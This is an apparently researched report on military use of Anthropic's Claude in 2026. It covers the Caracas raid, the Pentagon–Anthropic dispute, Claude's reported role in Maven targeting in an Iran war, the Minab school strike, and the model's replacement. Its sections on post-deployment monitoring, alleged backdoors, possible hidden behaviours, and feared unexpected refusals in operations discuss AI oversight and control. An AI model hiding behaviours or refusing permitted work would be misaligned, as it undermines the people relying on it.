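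Anthropic developed separate models called Claude Gov for national security customers, and the Pentagon has used them through partner platforms since March 2025. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in April 2026, explains that the company trained them to handle classified material that a commercial version might refuse. The model that military users had in January 2026 was therefore probably a Claude Gov model rather than one of the Claude 3 or 3.5 models named in the announcement. The 2024 agreement had opened a channel through which Anthropic could supply newer models, so an observer who tracked only the named models would have missed Claude Gov.

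### The raid of 3 January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Maduro and his wife. Venezuela's defence ministry said the attack killed 83 people, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous "people familiar with the matter", reported on 13 February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Greek newspaper To Vima (2026) carried the Journal's article.

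The article does not specify what staff used Claude for, whether they used it to prepare for the raid or during it, or whether they accessed it through Maven or another Palantir product. The Journal noted only that such tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling autonomous drones, which covers most of the six-level scale. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation.

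Later accounts were more specific than the evidence allowed. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) describes "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing. The To Vima article mentions Claude and the bombing close together but does not connect them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), summarising an Axios report, refers to Claude helping to plan and execute the operation. A role in planning is plausible, because later that month Amodei listed operational planning among the military's uses of Claude, but he did not link it to this raid.

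The evidence that the military used Claude at all is stronger, because officials later discussed it on the record. In a March podcast, Michael worried about a software failure in "the next fight like this one". He also complained in a memo that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology "during a time of active military operations". In court, Anthropic did not deny that use and said it did not object to it. The court's ruling does not mention Venezuela or Palantir, but its description of the episode closely matches Michael's podcast account. This evidence is enough to put the raid at level 4, support of a live operation. No public evidence establishes that it reached level 5, in which the model nominates or ranks targets.

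The Pentagon's suppliers had agreed to a looser policy than Anthropic's general one, which bans facilitating violence. Several news reports on the raid quoted the general policy, which suggested that the military had broken the rules. Michael wrote that the agreed terms "clearly permitted" the use, and Anthropic raised no objection, although the two sides disagreed on almost everything else.

| Date | Event | Time since the announcement |
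|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2024 | The companies announce their agreement | |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov through partner platforms | 4 months |
| July 2025 | Anthropic receives its own Pentagon award | 8 months |
| 3 January 2026 | Raid on Caracas | 14 months |
| 13 February 2026 | The Journal reports that the raid involved Claude | 15 months |

The 2024 agreement came almost 14 months before the raid. Anthropic's direct award came only about six months before it, and the Journal's sources attributed the use of Claude to the Palantir partnership.

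Combat use may have started earlier. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes an order of 8 April 2026 in which three appeals judges wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". If they meant live operations, the lead time was less than eight weeks. But the phrase comes from a background summary and may refer to military work in general. The raid is the earliest dated case, so 14 months is best read as an upper limit.

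### Anthropic's question to Palantir

The raid turned a contract negotiation into a public dispute. Since autumn 2025 the Pentagon had been asking Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude by Pentagon staff, contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans.

According to Fortune (2026), Michael said on the All-In podcast in March that Anthropic asked Palantir after the raid whether the operation had used its AI. He said the Pentagon and Palantir both took the question as a possible threat to their access. Michael imagined a guardrail or a refusal stopping the software during a similar operation and leaving American troops at risk. He said he took the matter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and that the Pentagon's leaders realised how heavily they depended on one supplier with no alternative.

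His formal account is similar but more accusatory. In the memo of 2 March 2026 that the Pentagon used to justify designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he wrote that the company's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems". In a declaration filed two weeks later, he attributed the remark to an unnamed Anthropic executive speaking to a vendor of "operational support software".

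Anthropic described the inquiry as routine and denied that it had discussed specific operations with the Pentagon. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said in a declaration that Amodei had told officials, before the Pentagon acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to the use in question. The government did not dispute this.

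The two accounts differ mainly over what the question meant. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the government's evidence did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use of Claude. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that Anthropic tried to interfere. The Pentagon's alarm is easier to understand, because Anthropic was then refusing to drop two of its restrictions, and an official could reasonably wonder why it wanted to know about a raid.

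If Michael's version is right, Anthropic apparently could not watch its model at work on a classified network, or it would have had no need to ask Palantir. Since Michael knew about a conversation between two private companies, someone at Palantir had probably passed it on. An integrator may relay both the lab's rules and its doubts to the military, and the lab does not control how those doubts are presented.

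### What a lab can see and change after delivery

The lawsuits that followed produced the most detailed public evidence of what a lab can do once its model is inside a contractor's classified system. Anthropic filed declarations by Heck and by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, with its first complaint on 9 March 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Heck's declaration covers the negotiations and Ramasamy's the technology. Ramasamy filed a second declaration on 20 March, and the appeal brief followed in April. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a great deal to gain in court, but Judge Lin found that the government had offered nothing to rebut the company's evidence that it cannot reach or control its models after deployment.

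Anthropic cannot see the prompts that Pentagon users type. On its commercial service, it runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited version, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot access the scores, and this version cannot block a request or change the answer. Anthropic adds in its brief that it cannot operate or read any other monitoring tool attached to the running model.

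Anthropic also cannot alter or switch off the model. Ramasamy wrote in his declaration of 20 March that Anthropic had "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working", according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). The company says it has no back door and that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify a running model. A deployed model does not learn from use or change over time. The Pentagon can give engineers with security clearances access to a deployed model, but it supervises their work.

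Anthropic's influence therefore comes almost entirely before deployment. The company decides how to train a model and which requests it should refuse, then hands the finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. To change the model's behaviour later, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it. The cloud provider and the Pentagon each test the new model before approving it. Testers give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with answers from earlier models and people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests, and the Pentagon decides when to deploy the new model.

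Anthropic's lack of access also limits what its public statements can prove. After the raid, Anthropic's spokesman said that the company worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance. Amodei wrote that "to our knowledge" the two bans had not hindered the military's use of Claude. Both statements may be sincere, but neither was based on seeing what users did. A lab's silence is weak evidence that its model has not been used in combat, because the lab may not know.

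### The government's reply

Michael's memo described a much more powerful Anthropic. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He argued that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that could contain hidden biases or back doors. He also accused Anthropic of demanding a place in the operational decision chain. He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the two bans.

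Anthropic replied that it had never asked for a say in operations and had offered contract language disclaiming any veto. The two sides seem to have understood the same proposal differently. A lab that offers to consider exceptions may think it is being flexible, but a commander with minutes to decide would see having to phone the lab as asking for permission, even if the lab has no technical means of stopping him. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy.

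The government's claim about access after deployment did not hold up. In another declaration in the appeal, Michael listed ways he said Anthropic could still affect its models after delivering them, and he pointed to the cleared engineers. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that by May the government was arguing that the company might shut off its models because of its "ideological" views. By August, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government had backed away from the claim of back-door access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It relied instead on an argument about trust, saying that Anthropic could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before handing it over.

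That argument has more technical substance. A lab controls training, and testers can try only a small sample of possible prompts, so they might miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Such behaviour could also arise without sabotage. Ordinary safety training could cause the failure Michael described on the podcast, an unexpected refusal during an operation, and the health agency's trouble with commercial Claude shows that such refusals do happen in government work. But the same risk applies to every lab's models, including those from labs that accept "any lawful use". The Pentagon did not explain why its own tests would be inadequate for Claude in particular, nor did it report finding any tampering.

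Outside supporters of the Pentagon make a case that does not depend on sabotage. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical software creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, which Anthropic has said throughout the Pentagon is free to do. The courts have divided on whether it also justifies labelling the company a security risk. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and a month later the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

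Anthropic still has one form of leverage that neither side's technical evidence rules out. It can decline to supply new models, which the military needs to keep up with the frontier because a deployed model does not improve. If Anthropic declined, the old model would keep running in Palantir's software, under terms that Anthropic could not police.

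## The 2026 Iran war: what is known of the model's part in targeting

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, eight weeks after the Caracas raid. Claude was still part of Maven, although the Trump administration had announced a ban on Anthropic hours earlier. Newspapers soon reported that the model was helping the military choose targets. If those reports are right, Claude was used at level 5 of the six-level scale (nominating or ranking targets). The evidence from Venezuela does not establish use at that level. Officials who spoke publicly about AI credited Maven or unspecified "AI tools", and the details about Claude come almost entirely from anonymous sources and outside analysts.

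### More than 13,000 targets in 38 days

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. On 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days. After the first day, the average was about 324 a day, roughly a third of the opening pace. Klare gives part of the White House's breakdown, covering about 5,000 of the targets: more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base.

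The totals do not show how many of the targets AI suggested. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September that Maven had helped the military strike all 13,000 targets. But Maven also displays friendly aircraft and matches them with targets, so it can help with a strike on a site that analysts identified years ago.

RUSI writes that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history, and that its widespread use of AI seemingly made the rate possible. The inference is reasonable, but the rate also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how many targets staff have prepared in advance. Central Command, the US command for the Middle East, maintains a target list compiled over decades, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Staff could draw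 on that list when the war began, so striking 1,000 targets in a day would not have required software to find 1,000 new ones.

### What newspapers reported about Claude

The Washington Post published the most specific account. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises it as saying that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Responsible Statecraft adds that this happened while staff were preparing the strike plan, before the first attack. Proposing and ranking targets is level 5, but the Post's claim is about the combined system rather than Claude alone, and coordinates can come from a satellite image or an existing database without a language model.

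Bloomberg's sources said that Claude was central to Maven. This claim is about the model itself, but it does not specify what Claude did. Claude would be central to the platform if most users typed their questions to it, even if it never proposed a target.

The Guardian reported that Palantir's system also recommends weapons, based on what is in stock and how well each weapon has worked on targets of the same kind. It added that the system applies "automated reasoning" to the question of whether a strike would be legal. The legal evaluation would be a significant change, because military lawyers normally give this advice. However, the report describes Palantir's product and does not establish that officers in this war relied on its legal assessment. "Automated reasoning" could also mean a fixed set of rules, with no language model.

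The New York Times's sources came closest to saying that Claude itself helped find targets. They said it works with Maven to "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers", according to Futurism. The 18th Airborne Corps used the term "points of interest" in 2022 for the probable targets it passed to Ukraine. If the Times's sources used it in the same sense, Claude was helping to nominate targets, but they may have meant only places that deserved a closer look.

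Other claims are less useful. The Wall Street Journal reported that "AI tools" were helping to pick targets and assess damage, in a passage that does not name a model. According to Defense One (2026), a Pentagon logistics programmer told a local outlet, Week in Worcester, that the department had integrated "a Claude-based system" with "many core operational decisions". A logistics programmer might well know how widely the military had installed the software, but would not necessarily know what targeting staff did with it.

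Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, said in a video briefing on 11 March that AI systems helped staff sift through vast amounts of data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that the systems turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". He did not attribute the gain to any particular model.

| Claim | Subject of the claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days | Maven | Named official (Stanley) |
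| AI tools turn hours or days of work into seconds | Unspecified AI | Named official (Cooper) |
| Hundreds of suggested targets, with coordinates and rankings | Maven with Claude | Anonymous (Washington Post) |
| Claude is central to Maven | Claude | Anonymous (Bloomberg) |
| Claude helps identify "points of interest" | Claude | Anonymous (New York Times) |
| Maven recommends weapons and evaluates legal grounds | Palantir's product | No named official (Guardian) |
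| Commanders can use Claude and Maven to list and rank targets by type | Maven with Claude | No named official (Klare) |
| Claude coordinates other software and does not recommend targets | Claude | Inference by outside analysts (Forecast International) |

The evidence that Claude reached level 4, support of a live operation, is strong, because sources told several newspapers that it was used in Maven during the war. There is also good evidence that Maven as a whole reached level 5, since senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets. It remains unproven that Claude itself reached level 5. If it did, the lead time was almost 16 months from the Palantir agreement of November 2024, or about seven and a half months from Anthropic's direct award in July 2025.

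### The case for a smaller role

Forecast International argues that commentators mistook Claude for the main driver of American targeting in Iran. Its description of Claude's role comes from Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who said the model synchronises the other programs within Maven. On this account, Maven could still work without Claude, but officers would have to do more steps by hand. It also cites the historian Kevin Baker, who points out that software for combining data and assessing bomb damage is older than large language models.

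Baker is right about the software's history, but that history does not show which program did the work in 2026, because a military can transfer a task from an old program to a new one. Joshi's description is more relevant, but, as Forecast International acknowledges, it does not explain the synchronising. A model that selects which database to search and which results to show first can influence an officer's choice of target without recommending one.

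Maven's record in Ukraine supports the case that Claude played a smaller role, because the 18th Airborne Corps could already share more than 200 points of interest in a day before Palantir added Claude. Image recognition, older software and a large staff could therefore have produced the Post's "hundreds of targets". Claude may have made the work faster, but the number of suggestions does not prove that it did.

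RUSI also emphasizes the whole platform. Its analysts reject the idea that an algorithm simply takes in raw data and produces a finished, approved target. But they do not say which parts of Maven's work Claude did and which image recognition did, so their analysis does not confirm that Claude's part was minor. Their larger complaint is that the debate about targeting has distracted from AI's use in logistics, translation and training.

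The Post, however, reported that commanders had become so dependent on the system that the administration would use government powers to keep the technology if Amodei ordered the military to stop using it. Officials would have less reason to consider this if Claude were dispensable, though they may simply have feared the disruption of changing any part of Maven during a war, or objected on principle to a supplier's veto. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact. Even if he is right, Claude may have done important work that another language model could also do.

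### Records that would settle the disagreement

Maven's records would be the best evidence. For each target, they might show whether the nomination began with an image-recognition alert, an entry in an intelligence database, an analyst's work or an answer from Claude. If an officer asked Claude to rank the missile batteries near a port and then copied its ranking into the strike plan, that would be level 5. If Claude only summarised reports on batteries that analysts had already ranked, it would be level 4.

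The prompts matter as much as the answers, because an officer who asks "what should we strike next?" gives the model far more influence than one who asks for the latest report on a known site. The records would also need to include rejected suggestions, because a high rejection rate would be some evidence that officers were exercising judgment. A rate near zero could mean either that the suggestions were very good or that nobody was really checking them.

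Reviewers could measure how much Claude contributed by comparing the speed and error rates of units with and without access to a language model, working on similar targets under the same rules. Comparing results before and after the military replaced Claude in 2026 would be a weaker test, because the replacements were also language models and the workload probably changed too. The Pentagon and Palantir are likely to hold the records needed for these comparisons, but Anthropic is not.

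### Sankar's claim about planning time

In an interview on CBS's Face the Nation on 11 October, Sankar said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person could now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

Four hours is 14,400 seconds, which leaves 14.4 seconds of planning time per strike. For the older method, assume that each of the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days:

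50 people × 10 days × 8 hours = 4,000 hours of work, or 4 hours per strike

The claim therefore amounts to a thousandfold reduction in labour, or more if wartime shifts are longer. An earlier Georgetown University study of Maven found a hundredfold reduction, with 20 people in an artillery unit doing the work of 2,000 staff. The two figures do not contradict each other because they cover different tasks, but Sankar is an executive at the company that sells the software.

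The figure's meaning depends on which tasks Sankar counts as planning. Plausibly, the planner starts with a list of targets and uses software to assign aircraft, weapons and times. The software can do this for the whole list at once, so the planner does not necessarily spend 14 seconds considering each strike.

Much of the work on a strike falls outside that task, including the intelligence behind the target list, the legal advice and the commander's approval. Forecast International, again drawing on Joshi, adds that staff must turn the list into a war plan and orders for aircraft up to two days ahead. Software may shorten several of these steps, but a four-hour planning session cannot include years of intelligence work or another person's approval.

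Legal review alone would take far longer than four hours of one person's time. If a lawyer spent only ten minutes on each target, an invented figure, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 21 lawyers. Lawyers may review many targets well before a war. But if planning becomes a thousand times faster and review does not, review becomes the slowest step, and commanders have a reason to shorten it. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

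"People jump immediately to something like AI picking the targets," Sankar said. "That's not what's happening." He described targeting as a process, which fits published accounts of how the military works. His description does not address Amaral's concern, because officers can approve every target and still rely too heavily on the software's list.

### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN investigators later concluded that several had hit it. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until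 a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and some early news reports gave at least 175. Airwars later identified 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The UN investigators also counted 157, which is the best-documented figure, but there has been no final official count.

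President Trump initially blamed Iran. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still showed the building as part of the base. If the wall went up when Amnesty believes it did, the data was about a decade old. Anyone comparing the data with recent satellite images could have seen that a wall now separated the building from the base.

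The Pentagon has not published its investigation. After a strike, analysts normally complete a battle damage assessment in stages. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that they finished the first two stages within a week, and that these pointed to American responsibility. Military leaders then held off for months on ordering the third, a review of the intelligence behind the strike, which is the stage most likely to show where the bad data entered the process and who failed to notice it. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

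The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building and had not gone astray from the naval base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It reached a similar legal conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

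The UN mission concluded that American forces aimed at the building and were reckless in failing to establish what it was, but not that they knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in the Antiwar.com article *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school, which could be misread as saying that they knew. The mission described the failure as "beyond mere negligence" and cited civil society organisations that considered outdated intelligence part of the most likely explanation. The findings concern how the military checked its targets and do not assign a role to AI.

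The findings are not legally binding, and the US government rejected them. A White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Neither response addressed the age of the intelligence. The mission had written to the US government three times without a reply.

### Whether AI contributed to the error

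Bloomberg investigated the strike in September 2026 and reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that some Central Command staff relied on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified the site as a school, flaws in two intelligence databases, and a delayed transition between them. When Bloomberg asked about these problems, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both databases, did not address them directly and instead pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

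Bloomberg's report is more serious for Palantir than the earlier coverage, but it does not establish which part of Maven was at fault. Maven could have recommended a target from an outdated military entry in a database. An image-recognition model could also have mistaken the building for a military one, or a language model could have placed it on a list without using the note. The evidence of outdated data fits the database explanation best. No public evidence shows that Claude selected the school or that an image-recognition model misidentified it.

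Military sources have mostly blamed people for the mistake. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and called it "human error in wartime". Investigators were then still examining whether AI models or other data-processing software had contributed. When reporters asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office about AI, it referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment during the investigation. Hegseth said on 60 Minutes that the United States never targets civilians. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

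Petraeus is probably right, but AI could still have contributed to a human decision. According to Semafor, former military leaders would have expected military lawyers to examine the standing target list and human reviewers to look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who noticed anything odd would normally have sent the site for further analysis, including by computer vision. With more than 1,000 targets to strike on the first day, reviewers may have had very little time for each. Forecast International suggests that the speed of targeting overwhelmed Central Command's ability to verify its data, though it calls this explanation somewhat speculative.

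The failure may have had causes other than AI. RUSI's analysts think the Trump administration's cuts to the offices responsible for limiting civilian harm probably made it worse. Hegseth had also said there would be "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war. Outdated maps led to mistaken strikes long before language models existed, and a rushed staff could have made this error with paper files. To judge AI's contribution, an investigator would need to know how the building got onto the strike list, what Maven displayed about it, who reviewed it and for how long. The unpublished Pentagon investigation may contain some of this information.

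### Central Command's new procedures

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing military databases with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon has also announced an AI agent initiative, which The Decoder describes as a step in the same direction.

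Checking the target against a public map could have caught the error in Minab if the map had labelled the building a school, because the map would have been independent of the old military record. Comparing recent satellite images with older ones might have revealed the new wall. Asking a language model to review the same outdated record would have been much less useful, since the model might have repeated the mistake more convincingly. All of these checks also depend on a person having the time to investigate a warning and the authority to remove the target from the list.

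## Replacing Claude in Maven

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven with other labs' models. The change is a natural test of whether the lab or the integrator determines what the military does with AI. If the lab does, losing Anthropic should have changed what officers could do in Maven. Officers seem to have carried on with much the same work, as one would expect if the integrator does. But the test is imperfect, because the Pentagon rather than Palantir decided to remove Claude and wanted replacements without Anthropic's limits.

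### Two limits and a deadline

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over GenAI.mil, an unclassified chatbot service for Pentagon staff, rather than Maven. In autumn 2025 they discussed adding Claude to the service. During those discussions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

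Amodei defended the limit on mass surveillance mainly by pointing to gaps in the law. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was that current models are not reliable enough to run them, though he wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

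The Pentagon objected to a supplier's veto on practical grounds as well as in principle. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) argued that both categories had large grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Suppose an officer picks an area and a drone attacks any radar it finds there. The two sides could reasonably disagree about whether the weapon is fully autonomous, because a person chose the area but software chose the target.

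Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as indispensable.

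At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred the military's contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

Negotiations were still under way when Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon announced that the designation was "effective immediately", as Fortune (2026) reported. Its chief information officer also gave military organisations 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

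### From the ban to the last Claude users

The military's use of Claude in the war with Iran did not breach Trump's order, because the phase-out had just started. Hegseth's order had Anthropic serving the Pentagon for up to six more months, and Amodei had already offered to keep the company's models available during a handover.

Private contractors moved faster. Alexander Harstrick, an investor in defence start-ups, told CNBC that ten companies in his firm's portfolio had backed away from Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A small company that depends on military contracts could not safely wait for a court to decide whether Hegseth's order was legal.

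Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's own classified systems took longer. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks, as Scientific American reported. But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Michael told journalists that by 10 September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven and the Pentagon's other Palantir work had moved "months ago".

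Sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven around the end of September. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, the Pentagon had aimed to stop by the end of August but was delayed because Claude was in several systems. On 11 October Sankar said on CBS that Claude had "already been replaced".

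| Date in 2026 | Reported status of Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Six-month phase-out begins | Trump's order |
| 5 March | Military organisations have 180 days to remove it | Pentagon chief information officer |
| June | Pentagon is testing replacements on classified systems | Tech Times |
| 10 September | Gone from Maven for months; 90% of classified work moved | Michael |
| About the end of September | Still in Maven | BBC's sources |
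| 5 October | Pentagon has stopped using it | BBC |
| 11 October | Already replaced | Sankar |

Michael and the BBC's sources may both be right. Military commands have their own versions of Maven, which may have replaced Claude on different dates. Users also build their own applications on Palantir's software, and an application set to use Claude would keep using it until someone changed the setting. Michael may have considered the move complete once Maven's main functions ran on other models, while an officer who could still select Claude would have said it was still there.

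Michael's motives may also have influenced his account, since he was waiting for an appeals ruling and had reason to show that the Pentagon could manage without Anthropic. The BBC's sources were anonymous and may have known only part of the system. If Michael's account and the June report of testing are both accurate, most of Maven switched in early summer, four or five months after the order, and the last users switched about seven months after it.

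### How users switch models

Maven can change language models because the model is only one component. When an officer types a question, a typical system of this kind sends it to the model with standing instructions and a list of available searches. The model returns a search request, which the software runs on the records the officer has permission to see.

An administrator switches models by configuring the software to use a different one. The map, databases and access rules stay the same. The new model needs an approved host on the classified network and must pass security tests. The administrator can then offer it alongside the old one and let staff try the same task on both.

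Palantir leaves much of the choice of model to users. Stan reports Sankar as saying that the people who build AI applications pick the models for them, and that the ability to switch has driven Palantir's commercial growth. One team in a headquarters could therefore summarise reports with GPT while another that needs quick answers uses Grok.

Switching models takes work, even if changing the setting takes a minute. Models respond differently to the same instructions, and a new one may return a search request in a format the software cannot read. It may also refuse requests that the old one accepted. Staff have to repeat their tests and often rewrite the instructions for each application. An organisation with hundreds of small applications could easily spend months on this.

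Sankar said that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Of these suppliers, Nvidia therefore has the least control over military use. Anthropic could at least decline to supply a newer Claude, but Palantir or the Pentagon can download Nemotron and retrain it themselves, for instance to make it refuse fewer requests.

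### What officials said about the replacements

Michael told reporters that military users of Maven who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok "way faster than both of them". He cited no error rates or test results, and Grok's speed does not show that its answers are accurate. Users may also have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude, because the Pentagon had little reason to approve a newer version from a supplier it was removing.

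Sankar's claim of "no operational impact" fits the continued growth in Maven's users during 2026. But many of those users may never use a language model, so the growth cannot show whether the new models do the work as well as Claude did.

Officials who used GenAI.mil gave Vincent more mixed accounts. One had told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another, who pays for Claude privately, could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This official blamed the difference on the government software, which offered no way to build agents or use the model inside an email inbox. GenAI.mil is a separate service from Maven, but the complaint supports the view that the product around a model can matter more than the choice of model.

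Michael's best argument for the change is that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, because the leading model changes often and the military's only supplier might fall behind. This argument does not depend on how the models compare in quality.

Neither Michael nor Sankar named an operation in which the military had used a replacement model. Michael's remarks show that officers had used ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, which establishes level 2 on the six-level scale (availability on a military network) and probably level 3 (analysis or planning). Vincent writes, without giving an operation or a date, that the Pentagon deploys its new range of models "to support real-world operations", which suggests level 4. The replacements probably played little part in the first 38 days of bombing in Iran, since the Pentagon was still testing them in June. It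 is unclear whether any of them has supported a particular raid or strike since then.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. The law at issue in California covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at issue in Washington, refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. An American company that openly limits the use of its product fits the second wording more easily than the first, which partly explains why the rulings differed.

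On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond before imposing penalties. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic also went beyond the statute, which covers only certain sensitive systems.

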